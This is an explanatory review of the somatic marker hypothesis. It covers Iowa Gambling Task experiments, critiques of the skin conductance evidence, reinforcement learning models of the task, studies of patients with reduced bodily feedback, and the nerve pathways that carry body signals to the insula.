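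Both groups sweated after they won or lost money. After a number of cards, the healthy players also began to sweat before choosing, and they sweated more before choosing from a bad deck. The patients did not develop this response.

Damasio had predicted this pattern, but the experiment found only that the sweating and the good choices occurred together. A player's suspicion of a deck could have caused both. The difference between reacting and anticipating is also less sharp than it first seems, since the laboratory later reported that patients responded less strongly to large losses than healthy people did.

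In later work from the laboratory, about 20 per cent of healthy adults who described themselves as high-risk takers chose more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones. Unlike the patients, they sweated before choosing. Bechara's group concluded that these people receive a warning and override it, whereas the patients never receive one. But many of these risk-takers sweated slightly less before choosing from the bad decks than from the good ones, so if sweating is the warning, they seem to have had little to override.

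### What players said as they went along

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, tested whether the bodily response comes before or after a player understands the game. They recorded the skin conductance of ten healthy people and six patients with vmPFC damage during play. After the 20th card, and every ten cards after that, the researchers stopped the game to ask the players what they thought was going on, and used the answers to divide each game into four periods.

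| Period | What the player could say | What the healthy players did |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-punishment | Had not yet met a penalty | Preferred A and B, with no significant sweating before choices |
| Pre-hunch | Had met penalties but had no idea what was going on | Began to sweat before choices, and showed a hint of a move away from A and B |
| Hunch, from about card 50 on average | Guessed that some decks were riskier, without being sure | Kept sweating before choices, and clearly preferred C and D |
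| Conceptual, from about card 80 on average | Could say which decks were good or bad and why | Kept sweating before choices, and clearly preferred C and D |

Three of the ten healthy players never reached the conceptual period, but they played as well as the others. None of the patients reported a hunch or developed an anticipatory response. Three of the six did reach the conceptual period, but they kept choosing from the bad decks even though they could explain which ones were bad.

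Bechara's group concluded that a bodily signal had begun to push healthy players towards the good decks before they knew why those decks were good. This would support Damasio's claim about covert markers, but the evidence is thin. Sweating rose in the pre-hunch period, but it did not differ significantly between good and bad decks in any period. If players sweat about as much before every deck, the response might show that they have become nervous about losing money, but it can't steer them away from particular decks. There was also only a hint of a move towards the good decks in the pre-hunch period, and the players may have known more than they said.

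The second conclusion was that without markers "overt knowledge may be insufficient" for choosing well. The three patients who understood the game and still lost are the more striking result, since they resemble Elliot, who could list good options and still not know what to do. Their losses are hard to explain if good decisions need only good information. But they were only three of six patients, so the true share among patients like these could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to seven in eight.

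### Damage to the amygdala

Damasio proposed that the vmPFC triggers emotions through the amygdala, so damage to the amygdala should also impair decisions. Bechara, Hanna Damasio, Antonio Damasio and Gregory Lee tested this in 1999, in *Different contributions of the human amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex to decision-making*. They compared five patients who had lost the amygdala on both sides, five with vmPFC damage on both sides, and 13 healthy people.

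Patients with vmPFC damage and patients with amygdala damage both chose badly, and neither group developed anticipatory responses. After the cards were turned over, the vmPFC patients sweated when they won or lost money, but the amygdala patients did not.

The two patient groups differed in a similar way in a conditioning experiment. Experimenters showed people slides of plain colours and followed one of the colours with a startlingly loud noise. Healthy people soon start to sweat when they see that colour, before any noise. The vmPFC patients learned this response too, but the amygdala patients did not.

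Bechara's group concluded that amygdala damage and vmPFC damage interrupt the process at different points. For a person without an amygdala, losing $1,250 produces no bodily reaction, so the person has nothing to connect with the deck. A person with vmPFC damage has the reaction but cannot bring it back later by thinking about the deck. This fits the hypothesis well, but a simpler explanation fits the amygdala patients equally well. If losing money meant little to them, they would have had no reason to avoid the bad decks, with or without bodily signals.

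To test more directly whether vmPFC patients can re-experience emotions, the group then asked eight of them to recall events from their own lives that had made them angry, afraid, happy or sad. All of them could feel anger again, and their bodies responded. Fear returned less reliably, and most had difficulty calling up happiness or sadness. In the earlier picture study, the patients who had not sweated while silently watching disturbing slides responded normally when they had to describe what they saw. The damage seems to make it harder, but not impossible, for thoughts and sights to cause emotions. This fits the hypothesis, but makes it harder to predict when a particular patient will lack a marker.

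By 2000 the Iowa laboratory had recorded skin conductance during the game in 15 patients with vmPFC damage. The experiments of 1996, 1997 and 1999 included seven, six and five such patients, a total of 18, so some must have taken part more than once. The three studies are therefore not independent confirmations, and one unusual patient could have influenced several of the results.

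## Whether players decide by feeling or by knowledge

The 1997 experiment is evidence for covert markers only if the players did not know which decks were good when they began to choose well. Bechara's group judged what the players knew from two broad questions, one about what was going on in the game and one about how they felt about it. Research on unconscious learning had already shown that such questions miss much of what people know. A player may not mention a suspicion because she is unsure of it, the question may not bring the relevant fact to mind, or she may say little because she is bored or shy.

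### More detailed questions

The psychologists Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, ran the game with 40 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. At the same points in the game as in 1997, half of them answered the original questions and half a detailed questionnaire. Players given the questionnaire rated each deck, estimated its net result, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one for the rest of the game. They also estimated how much each deck paid per card, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and how large the average loss was. The experimenters used these last three estimates to calculate what each player should expect from a deck. A player who said that deck B paid $100 a card and took back $1,250 on one card in ten was describing an average loss of $25 a card, even if she had not calculated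 it.

The two groups played about equally well, so the longer questionnaire probably did not teach people the game. The students who answered the original questions also reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997. But most of those who answered the detailed questions knew the better decks at every stop, including the first, and on every measure. They reported the better decks more reliably than they chose them. When players chose well, they could nearly always name a good deck. The two simplest measures had only four exceptions each in the whole experiment, and two of those came from a student who seemed to pick cards at random.

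Maia and McClelland defined the better decks as the two that had so far paid that particular player the most per card. Since A and B look better early on, a student at card 20 could count as knowing the right strategy while favouring a deck that would lose her money in the end. This standard is fair, because a player has only her own experience to go on, but it does not show when the students discovered that C and D were the good decks. Maia and McClelland (2005) analysed this separately and found that by card 50, at least 80 per cent of the students knew it on every measure.

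In the 1997 experiment, healthy players on average clearly preferred decks C and D from about card 50. Players therefore seem to gain explicit knowledge about as early as they start to play reliably well, so there is no period in which only a covert marker could explain their choices. However, this compares two different groups of players, and the Carnegie Mellon experiment did not measure skin conductance.

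Being able to answer a question about the decks also does not prove that the answer guided the choice. Maia and McClelland acknowledged this and said they had not ruled out unconscious influences. They suggested giving players a second task that occupied their working memory. If people still played well, they would probably be relying on something other than deliberate reasoning. They also noted that the game makes reasoning unusually easy, because players can take as long as they like, see each result as an exact sum, and choose from decks whose payoffs hardly change. The shopkeeper considering her friend's boatyard has none of these advantages. The experiment therefore weakens the 1997 evidence more than it weakens the general idea that people sometimes act on signals they have not noticed.

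### The reply from Iowa

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues accepted the new findings but denied that they undermined the hypothesis. They argued that what mattered was whether an emotional signal was present, and that a player could have one with or without knowing the facts. They added that the hypothesis came from patients like Elliot and was not developed to explain the card game.

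This is a good defence of the broad claim that emotion helps people decide, but a poor one of the narrower claim in the 1997 paper's title, that people make good choices before they know the good strategy. The reply repeated that healthy players had begun to prefer the good decks before they knew which decks were good, but that early preference was never statistically significant.

The reply also argued that the players' sweating could not have resulted from knowledge, because it began when they had at most a hunch. Maia and McClelland answered that no significant difference in sweating between good and bad decks had appeared before the hunch period, and that by then, around card 50, most of the students in their own study already knew which decks were good.

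Another problem with the sweating evidence is that the bad decks in the original game also have the larger swings between winning and losing. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment in which Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger swings. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, and still chose them more often. The sweating may therefore reflect how much is at stake. Bechara and the Damasios suggested that it accompanied an unpleasant state in the original game and a pleasant one in the modified game. That is possible, but some other bodily signal would then have to distinguish the two states, and the Iowa group had not produced evidence of one.

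The reply is most persuasive about the patients who could explain which decks were bad and still chose them. Bechara and colleagues asked why these patients did not sweat if knowledge causes the sweating. Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might cut the connections from knowledge to both action and the sweat glands. The earlier picture study fits this suggestion, since patients who knew that a picture ought to disturb them did not sweat at it either. On this reading, sweating is a by-product of understanding and does not guide anything. On Damasio's reading, the patients lack the emotional signal that turns understanding into action. Both readings predict a patient who understands, does not sweat and chooses badly, so these cases show that knowledge is not enough to choose well, but not what else is needed.

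Healthy students also did not always act on what they knew, which Bechara and colleagues took as further evidence that knowledge does not guarantee good decisions. Maia and McClelland offered a simpler explanation, that a player who is unsure about the four decks should sometimes try one that looks worse to find out whether it is.

### First impressions and reversal learning

Maia and McClelland, like Dorothy Bishop before them, proposed that the patients' difficulty was in giving up an old preference. By their count, a player who keeps choosing deck B is $900 ahead after nine cards and $250 behind after the tenth, when the first penalty arrives. To play well, she has to abandon a deck she has learned to like during the game. Psychologists call this ability *reversal learning*.

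In 1994 Edmund Rolls and his colleagues tested whether patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes could adapt when a rule changed. One of two patterns appeared on a touch screen. Touching the first won a point and touching the second lost one. Once the patients had learned this, the experimenters reversed the rule. The patients could report the change but kept responding as before. They resemble the card players who could say which decks were bad and still chose them.

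In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) applied this idea to the gambling task. Two years earlier they had found that patients with damage confined to the vmPFC could learn a simple rule but had trouble reversing it, and that those with more trouble coped worse in daily life. In the new study, patients with vmPFC damage and patients with dorsolateral damage both played the original game badly. Fellows and Farah then reordered the cards within each deck so that A and B no longer looked better at the start, though they still lost money in the long run. With this order, the vmPFC patients' overall performance was indistinguishable from that of healthy people. Fellows and Farah concluded that trouble with reversal largely explained the vmPFC patients' poor play but not that of the dorsolateral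 patients.

This is a serious difficulty for the somatic marker hypothesis. If the patients fail because nothing marks the bad decks as bad, they should fail whatever the order of the cards. The result also counts against the diagnosis of "myopia for the future". As Maia and McClelland point out, no card in the game has a delayed cost. Any penalty comes with the card, so even a player who cares only about the next result can learn that a card from deck B loses money on average. The version in which every card costs money does not support the diagnosis either. Its bad decks cost less per card, so they too look better until the good decks start to pay back, and a patient who cannot drop a first preference would also lose.

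The first of three answers from Bechara and colleagues was that reversal itself needs an emotional "stop" signal, so a failure to reverse is a failure of markers. This may be true, but it gives markers a much smaller role than guiding decisions in general. Maia and McClelland also doubted that the stop signal would need the body. The vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, and damage to the parts of the striatum that receive those connections also impairs reversal. The signal could therefore plausibly travel directly, without involving the body, although the connection does not prove that the brain uses it for this purpose.

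Their second answer was that many vmPFC patients, like Elliot, perform excellently on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. But that test requires a person to switch from sorting by one feature to sorting by another, for example from colour to shape. In a reversal task, the person attends to the same feature throughout, and only the rewards are switched. Maia and McClelland cite evidence that the two kinds of change depend on different parts of the frontal lobes.

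The third answer is better. The 1994 experiment found that the patients leave a bad deck after a large penalty but soon return to it, which looks more like forgetting a loss, or giving too much weight to the latest result, than like being stuck. Bechara and colleagues cite a modelling analysis by the psychologist Julie Stout in which the patients' choices followed the most recent outcome rather than the whole history. The reshuffled game is a problem for this explanation too, because a player who follows only the latest card should have trouble whatever the order of the cards.

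Newer lesion studies suggest that vmPFC damage impairs several abilities, so a single deficit, whether in somatic markers or in reversal learning, looks unlikely to explain all of these patients' difficulties. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that patients overlooked relevant information and looked less far ahead when planning moves in a game called Four-in-a-Row. In a simpler task with choices at most two steps deep, 30 vmPFC patients did no worse than 19 patients with damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people. However, none of the three groups showed signs of planning with a mental model in that task, so it could hardly have revealed a loss of planning. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) report that the damage also impairs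 learning on other people's behalf.

### Why healthy people like deck B

The comparison with patients assumes that healthy players learn to choose decks C and D. *Performance of healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* (2013) tested this assumption with two literature reviews and an analysis of eight data sets. Healthy players often preferred the decks with rare losses, B and D, but they differed a great deal from one another. They also switched decks about as often late in the game as early on, so they did not explore at first and then settle down.

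*Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* found no significant difference between the number of cards that players took from B, a losing deck, and from D, a winning one, even in a second stage of play. Clinical groups also favour deck B. In *Iowa Gambling Task performance in individuals with schizophrenia*, players took on average about 14 more cards from B than from A and 8 more from B than from C. *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Bull, Tippett and Addis, 2015) starts from the point that the usual criteria class many healthy players as impaired.

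The usual score hides this pattern. Someone who takes 50 cards from B and 50 from D scores zero, the score expected from random choice, although she has consistently avoided frequent losses. The pattern also complicates the case for markers, because these players have an intact vmPFC and presumably normal emotions, yet many of them like a deck that costs them money. If markers steer them, the markers must respond more to the frequency of losses than to their size. Damasio can accept this, because he never held that markers are always right, but it makes choosing C and D a poor test of whether somebody has them.

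### A player in three equations

Mathematical models of the task explain more precisely why players like deck B. They treat a player as someone who learns a value for each deck from experience. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Models for the Iowa Gambling Task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) sets out the equations of the main early models. *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns* (Nedaei Janbesaraei, Hadian Rasanan and colleagues, 2024) describes PVL-Delta, a model with three steps, as a hybrid of two of these.

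The first step turns the net result of a card, X, into a *utility*, u, which is how good or bad the result is for this player:

u = X^s if X is zero or more

u = −w × |X|^s if X is negative

The number s, between 0 and 1, controls how much the size of a result matters. If s is 1, winning $200 is twice as good as winning $100. If s is close to 0, all wins count about the same, and so do all losses. The number w is the weight of losses relative to gains. If w is above 1, a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases, and if w is below 1, it hurts less.

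The second step updates the expected value, E, of the deck that the player has just chosen:

new E = old E + a × (u − old E)

The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between what she got and what she expected. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error that she adds to her expectation. If a is large, the latest card strongly influences what she expects next.

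The third step turns the four values into probabilities. The chance that she chooses deck B next is

P(B) = e^(θ × E(B)) ÷ the sum of e^(θ × E) over all four decks

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. If θ is 0, she picks at random, and the larger θ is, the more consistently she picks the deck with the highest value. In this model θ stays the same throughout the game.

For illustration, s is 0.5, which makes utility a square root, w is 1, a is 0.2, θ is 0.3, and every deck starts with a value of zero. The player draws repeatedly from deck B and meets the large penalty on the tenth card, as in Maia and McClelland's count. The last column applies if she has not yet tried the other decks.

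| Card from deck B | Net result | Utility | Old value | Prediction error | New value | Chance of choosing B next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | +$100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 38% |
| 2nd | +$100 | 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 50% |
| 3rd | +$100 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 59% |
| 9th | +$100 | 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 82% |
| 10th | −$1,150 | −33.9 | 8.7 | −42.6 | 0.1 | 26% |
| 11th | +$100 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 2.1 | 39% |

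She has lost $250 over the first ten cards, but the deck's value is almost exactly what it was at the start, and one more win makes it attractive again. Because utility depends on the square root of the amount won or lost, a loss of $1,150 has only about 3.4 times the utility of a $100 win, although it is 11.5 times as large. A few ordinary wins therefore outweigh it.

The same settings predict how she will come to feel about all four decks. Averaged over ten cards, the utility is about 5.6 for deck B, 4.9 for D, 3.5 for C and −0.9 for A. The two decks with rare losses, B and D, rank highest, as they do for many real players, and B ranks first even though it has the largest single loss.

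If only w changes, from 1 to 2, losses count double. The tenth card then lowers deck B's value to about −6.6, and the chance that she chooses it next falls to 4 per cent. Over ten cards, C and D now both have a higher average utility than B. The same learning rule can therefore produce both a player who prefers deck B and one who sensibly avoids it. Researchers look for the settings that make a real player's choices most probable, then compare these settings between groups.

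A different second step may explain why the patients returned to bad decks. In the original PVL model, the value of every deck shrinks towards zero on each turn, including decks the player did not choose. If values halve each turn and a penalty has left deck B at −24, its value will be −3 after three turns on other decks. Such a player avoids the deck briefly and then returns, as the vmPFC patients did in 1994. This also agrees with Stout's finding that recent outcomes dominated the patients' choices.

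### How well the models do

A model can fit one group of players because somebody chose settings that suit that group, so Steingroever and colleagues ran each of three models across its whole range of settings and recorded which patterns of play it produced. The oldest, the Expectancy Valence model, has a linear utility function and could not produce the preference for decks with rare losses. The other two could not produce a strong preference for the bad decks combined with frequent switching. Steingroever and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a suitable model.

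Nedaei Janbesaraei and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models, simulating 100 cards for each of about 778 million combinations of settings per model. They defined a marked preference for the bad decks as taking at least 65 of the 100 cards from A and B. Only 0.6 per cent of the settings of PVL-Delta, the model in the example above, produced this preference, so it explains the taste for deck B much better than it explains a player who takes most of her cards from both bad decks. A model called Value plus Sequential Exploration produced it with 22 per cent of its settings. This model gives each deck an extra value that can grow while the player leaves the deck alone, so she may try the decks in turn out of something like curiosity. It also fitted best across 45 data sets from healthy people, patients and simulated players, and the researchers suggested that the search for a model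 might be over. Some caution seems sensible, because a model that can easily produce every pattern rules out very little.

### What the equations leave open

These models don't represent heartbeats, sweating or feelings, yet they can reproduce gradual learning, the attraction of deck B, the differences among healthy people and perhaps the patients' returns to decks that had cost them money. Improvement on the Iowa Gambling Task is therefore not, by itself, evidence for somatic markers. The models also give reason to doubt that players must decide by either feeling or knowledge, since a player could update a deck's value without feeling anything or being able to report that value. Maia and McClelland made a similar point about unconscious learning in general, which many models explain by adjusting the strengths of connections in a network.

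But a model of this kind describes what a player computes, not how her brain computes it. The value E is a learned tag that makes an option more or less attractive, which is very close to what Damasio calls a marker. A supporter of the hypothesis could describe vmPFC damage as a fall in θ, so that a patient still learns what the decks are worth but the values no longer influence her choice. The value could consist of activity in the striatum, or it could influence the choice through a bodily change such as a tight stomach. To find out which, experimenters have to interfere with the body or with the brain's maps of it.

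## Whether the signal has to come from the body

If a player's brain relies on signals from her body to tell which decks are bad, her body should react differently before she picks from a bad deck than before she picks from a good one, and she should choose worse when her brain no longer receives those signals. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with the card game.

### What sweat can show

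Nearly all the evidence on the first prediction comes from skin conductance. It drifts over minutes as a person becomes more or less alert, and short rises appear on top of this drift, some in response to an event and some spontaneous. Experimenters usually measure skin conductance in the five seconds before a player picks a card and treat the result as her reaction to that deck. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, point out that this measurement probably mixes reactions to the deck with general arousal. Spontaneous rises become more frequent when someone pays close attention to a task, so a concentrating player could both sweat more and play better without having any marker.

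Sweating also develops slowly, which makes it hard to tell whether a rise began before the player decided or while she was waiting to see the card. In 2003 Amiez and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a simplified gambling game. Dunn and colleagues report that the monkeys' skin responses occurred after the animals had chosen, while they were expecting a reward. If the same is true of people, the "anticipatory" response comes too late to guide the choice. It is also hard to tell which deck a response belongs to, because a player may consider all four before taking a card from one. Healthy players take most of their cards from the bad decks early on, so they may sweat more before those choices partly because the game is still new.

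Even a well-timed skin response does not show whether the player expects something good or bad. *Multiple timescales of temporal context in risky choice* (2024) reports the skin responses of 46 people after they won, lost or took a safe option. The average responses to the three outcomes were almost the same size.

### When the good decks have the higher stakes

The main evidence that sweating reflects the stakes is a 2002 experiment by Tomb and colleagues. Players sweated more before drawing from the good decks when those decks carried the larger sums, but they still mostly chose them.

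| Version | Decks | Won in ten cards | Lost in ten cards | Net result | Sweating before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Good | $500 | $250 | Gains $250 | Less |
| Original | Bad | $1,000 | $1,250 | Loses $250 | More |
| Tomb's | Good | $2,250 | $1,500 | Gains $750 | More |
| Tomb's | Bad | $250 | $1,000 | Loses $750 | Less |

In *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, a philosophical critique, Colombetti (2008) takes this result as a sign that the response reflects the expected size of the next outcome, not long-term consequences. The decks with larger sums also had a wider spread between wins and losses, so the experiment cannot show whether people sweat because of the size of the sums or the spread.

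Bechara and the Damasios suggested that this sweating accompanied a pleasant state, or that it was an unconscious warning of a large penalty, which the players overrode because they consciously judged the decks to be good. Either could be true. But if both explanations are allowed, a stronger response can count as a marker whichever deck it precedes. And if the second is right, the players chose well by ignoring the marker.

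A later experiment removed the difference in stakes. Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, asked people to choose repeatedly between two "money machines" on a screen. Each choice won or lost 10 points, whichever machine they chose. One machine gave a win half the time throughout, while the other gave a win 70 per cent of the time for the first 40 turns and then, without warning, 30 per cent. In the first study 36 people played 100 turns, and in the second another 36 played 200 turns with a further switch after turn 120.

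Players soon preferred the better machine and partly adapted when it changed, but sweating before a choice did not reliably predict whether the choice was good. In the first study, people sweated more before choosing the worse machine during the first 40 turns, but this effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for how far into the game the players were. People also sweated more after losses than after wins in the first study, but the reverse was true in the second, although the two studies were nearly identical.

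This fits the idea that stakes cause the sweating, though the experiment is not decisive. With 36 people in each study, Wright and Rakow could have missed a weak effect. They also showed players what the other machine would have paid, so a player could do well by switching whenever she missed a better result, without forming a lasting impression of either machine.

### How strong the link is

In *Sweating the small stuff* (2019), Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues combined the results of experiments with healthy people. They expressed each result as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly.

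Across 15 experiments with 1,147 people, stronger responses before choices were associated with better play. The correlation (*r*) was 0.22, which means the two measures shared about 5 per cent of their variation (0.22 squared). Simonovic and colleagues describe this as a result about the overall strength of the response, but they also write that 14 of the 15 experiments used the difference between a player's responses to bad and good decks. The distinction matters because responses could steer a player away from the bad decks only if they differed between decks, whereas a general tendency to sweat could come from concentration.

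A second analysis, covering eight experiments with 678 people, tested that difference directly. Players sweated more before choosing from bad decks than from good ones, but the *r* was only 0.10, or about 1 per cent of the variation. Two experiments with 12 people each found an *r* of 0.73 and 0.77. The other six ranged from −0.06 to 0.22, and the largest, with 445 people, found 0.09. Simonovic and colleagues suspected that some experiments that found no difference had gone unpublished, in which case the true figure is even smaller.

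Some players also learn the game without the response. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into three equal groups by how well they played. Only the best group showed more sweating and a greater slowing of the heart before the bad decks. The middle group learned to choose well without either sign. In a study by Fernie and Tunney, 32 postgraduate students learned to play well after about 40 cards, although their sweating did not differ between the decks. The response therefore cannot be necessary for learning the task, unless some unmeasured bodily signal took its place.

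A bodily reaction to emotional events is not enough to play the card game well either. Naccache and colleagues studied a patient, RMB, with damage to the inner side of the left frontal lobe. RMB played badly but had normal verbal and bodily reactions to emotional pictures. This is a single case, and a normal reaction to pictures does not prove that RMB had normal markers for decks of cards.

Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues argue that most of these studies tested the wrong thing. The hypothesis says that a marker influences a particular choice at a particular moment, but averaging a player's 100 responses and comparing her with other players shows only whether people who sweat more play better. The relationship within one player can even be the reverse of the relationship between players. The group therefore reanalysed the data of 49 players, comparing each response with that player's own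 average.

Differences between players did not significantly predict risky choices, but changes within a player did. At the start of the game, a rise of one standard deviation above a player's own average increased her odds of picking a bad deck by 14 per cent. For a typical player, this takes the probability from about 55 to 58 per cent. After about the 30th card, the effect was no longer significant.

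Early in the game, when covert markers are supposed to help most, a stronger "warning" went with a greater chance of choosing the bad deck. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues regard this as consistent with the hypothesis. They suggest that markers begin as unnoticed warnings and steer people towards the safer decks only after players have formed intuitions about the decks. Tomb's explanation fits at least as well, since decks A and B pay twice as much per card.

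### Players with less feedback from the body

To find out whether the bodily response influences the choice or only accompanies it, researchers have studied people whose brains receive less information from their bodies. No single condition removes all of this information, because it travels through the spinal cord, the vagus nerve, the nerves of the face and the blood.

*Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage* (North and O'Carroll, 2001) compared healthy people with patients who had a complete spinal cord injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck. Such an injury paralyses the legs and much of the arms and blocks sensation from most of the body. It also cuts the brain off from the nerves that make the hands sweat, because those nerves leave the spinal cord below the injury. The patients played the card game as well as the healthy group.

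Heims and colleagues (2004) tested six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that destroys the nerves through which the brain controls the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. These patients can move and feel touch, but their hearts do not race and their palms do not sweat. If such changes guide decisions, the patients should have done badly on the gambling task, but they took significantly more cards from the good decks than the healthy group did. The small sample is a poor explanation for this result, because small samples usually hide differences between groups, and this study found a difference in the opposite direction from the one the hypothesis predicts.

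Two studies from the Iowa laboratory gave some support to the idea that the signal has to come from the body. In one, Bechara and colleagues found in 1998 that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which weakens the signals from the body's nerves, were mildly impaired at the Iowa gambling task. When Dunn and colleagues wrote their review, the group had published this result only as a conference abstract.

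In 2004 Martin and colleagues tested epilepsy patients who had vagus nerve stimulators implanted as treatment. The patients played the game twice, once while the device was secretly stimulating the nerve and once without stimulation. With stimulation they began with the bad decks and moved to the good ones, while without it they began with the good decks and moved away from them. This suggests that signals in the vagus nerve affect learning, but the patients' overall scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the study is weak evidence that the signals improve decisions.

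Other experimenters have added bodily arousal instead of removing it. In a doctoral thesis, Williams (2009) raised healthy players' arousal by having them tense their muscles or by increasing the sums at stake. Both made them play worse. Damasio's supporters can explain the muscle result, since Bechara and Damasio (2005) had suggested that a background body state may drown out the markers for particular options. Still, the finding shows that more arousal does not by itself improve choices.

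The most favourable experiment came from Barnaby Dunn, who led the critical review. In 2010 his group tested how accurately people could track their own heartbeats, and recorded their bodily responses during a card game that they had to play by intuition. Among players whose bodily responses favoured the good choices, those who sensed their heartbeats well chose better. Among players whose responses favoured bad choices, those who sensed their heartbeats well chose worse. This is what should happen if people use signals from the body, because someone who perceives a misleading signal clearly will be misled more. It is hard to explain if bodily responses are only a by-product of knowledge. However, the group did not change anybody's sensitivity to the heartbeat, so people who sense it well may differ in some other way that affects their choices.

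### A loop without the body

North and O'Carroll thought their result was compatible with the hypothesis if hormones and the nerves of the face matter more than signals through the spinal cord. Heims and colleagues noted that their patients still had normal feedback from their muscles. The as-if body loop could also explain both results, since patients who have lived with an injury for years may have learned to rely on it.

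Damasio had already written in 1996 that the body loop was "possibly used less frequently" than the as-if loop. If so, losing bodily feedback should do little harm to most adults' decisions, as North and O'Carroll found.

If this defence is right and adults mostly use the as-if loop, their palms need not sweat before a choice. The dry palms of Bechara's vmPFC patients in 1996 are then weaker evidence that those patients lacked markers. Supporters cannot treat sweating as a sign of a marker and also explain its absence by the as-if loop, because then no skin recording could count against the hypothesis.

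In 2004 Bechara proposed that people use the body loop when they are uncertain about the outcome and the as-if loop when they know it. Dunn and colleagues object that he did not explain why this should be so. The card game is uncertain at first, so if Bechara is right, people who cannot use the body loop should learn it badly. The patients with spinal injuries and autonomic failure did not learn it badly, so either his proposal is wrong or enough feedback reached their brains by other routes.

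Colombetti traces the difficulty of testing the hypothesis to Damasio's definition. A marker may be a change in the organs, muscles or hormones, or activity in the brain's maps of any of these, so an experimenter who rules out one source always leaves others. Dunn and colleagues thought it virtually impossible to test people in whom every bodily route was disturbed and the as-if loop was also not working.

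The as-if loop can be partly tested in patients with autonomic failure, because it needs working body maps. Critchley and colleagues scanned 15 of these patients in 2003 and found less grey matter than normal in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that helps regulate the body. Dunn and colleagues argue that the disease therefore weakens both loops, which makes it hard to explain why Heims's patients played well. But the reduced tissue may still work well enough, and the scans do not show whether it did.

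Dunn and colleagues also suggest scanning people with spinal injuries while they do the gambling task. If the as-if loop has taken over from the body, their body maps should be active before they choose, and more so than in healthy players. Activity in the insula alone would not show this, since the insula may do many things during a gamble. A stricter test would first record the brain pattern that appears when a person's body really is in an unpleasant state, then look for the same pattern before she rejects a bad option. If people regularly made good decisions without it, the as-if explanation would fail. Without such a test, "as-if body state" may be only another name for the learned value in the mathematical models.

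Colombetti distinguishes two hypotheses in Damasio's writings about what markers do. The first is that people need them to prefer any option at all, and the second is that people need them specifically to take long-term consequences into account. The Iowa patients with amygdala damage sweated neither before nor after their choices, yet they consistently preferred the bad decks, which counts against the first hypothesis. The card game cannot test the second because its losses are not delayed. Colombetti proposes testing it with choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. If markers make people farsighted, a bodily response should come before choices of the larger reward and not before choices of the smaller one.

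### Which claims the evidence supports

The evidence weighs against the claim that the body itself must change for a person to choose well, at least in the card game. According to Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues, Bechara and his co-authors, who defend the hypothesis, acknowledged in 2010 and 2018 that the body loop is its most vulnerable part, because the evidence for it is limited and does not establish causation. A weaker claim, that bodily signals sometimes influence decisions for better or worse, has some support from the heartbeat experiment and a little from vagus nerve stimulation.

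Skin conductance does not support the claim that markers act before a person is aware of them, because the difference in sweating between good and bad decks is tiny and may reflect the stakes. These experiments also reveal little about whether the vmPFC links situations to emotions, or whether emotion improves decisions, because patients with spinal injuries or autonomic failure still have an intact vmPFC and may still have emotions that depend more on the brain than on the body. Those two claims still rest on evidence from patients like Elliot. The as-if loop remains possible, but the main reason to believe in it is that people can make good decisions without much help from their bodies, which would also be expected if there were no somatic markers.

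## How body states become feelings

The somatic marker hypothesis assumes that people have feelings and describes how those feelings influence choices. Damasio's theory of consciousness has to explain how anyone comes to feel a body state at all. The weak evidence for the body loop does not count against this theory, because a player could feel her heart race even if that feeling had no effect on which cards she chose. The theory depends on how nerves carry signals from inside the body and on what happens to those signals along the way.

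### From the stomach to the insula

A man eats a large lunch and soon feels full. His stomach wall stretches and pulls on *mechanoreceptors*, nerve endings that respond to stretch. These send electrical pulses up the vagus nerve. Other nerve endings in his body respond to glucose, oxygen, acidity, temperature or tissue damage.

Each fibre belongs to a neuron whose cell body lies high in the neck, in a *ganglion* (a cluster of cell bodies outside the brain). One branch of the neuron runs down to the stomach, and the other runs up to the *nucleus tractus solitarius*, a group of neurons in the lowest part of the brainstem. Signals from different organs arrive in different places in this nucleus, forming a map of the man's insides. Neurons there pass the signals to the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal gray, and the thalamus relays them from there to the insula.

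When someone eats too fast and gets cramp, the pain signals travel mostly through the spinal cord rather than the vagus nerve. Thin fibres carry them to *lamina I*, the outermost layer of grey matter at the back of the cord. Most of these signals also go on to the brainstem, but some bypass it and reach the insula through the thalamus. Singer and Damasio suggest that the vagus nerve mainly carries signals about normal working conditions, while the spinal cord carries warnings of damage. They say this division needs more research.

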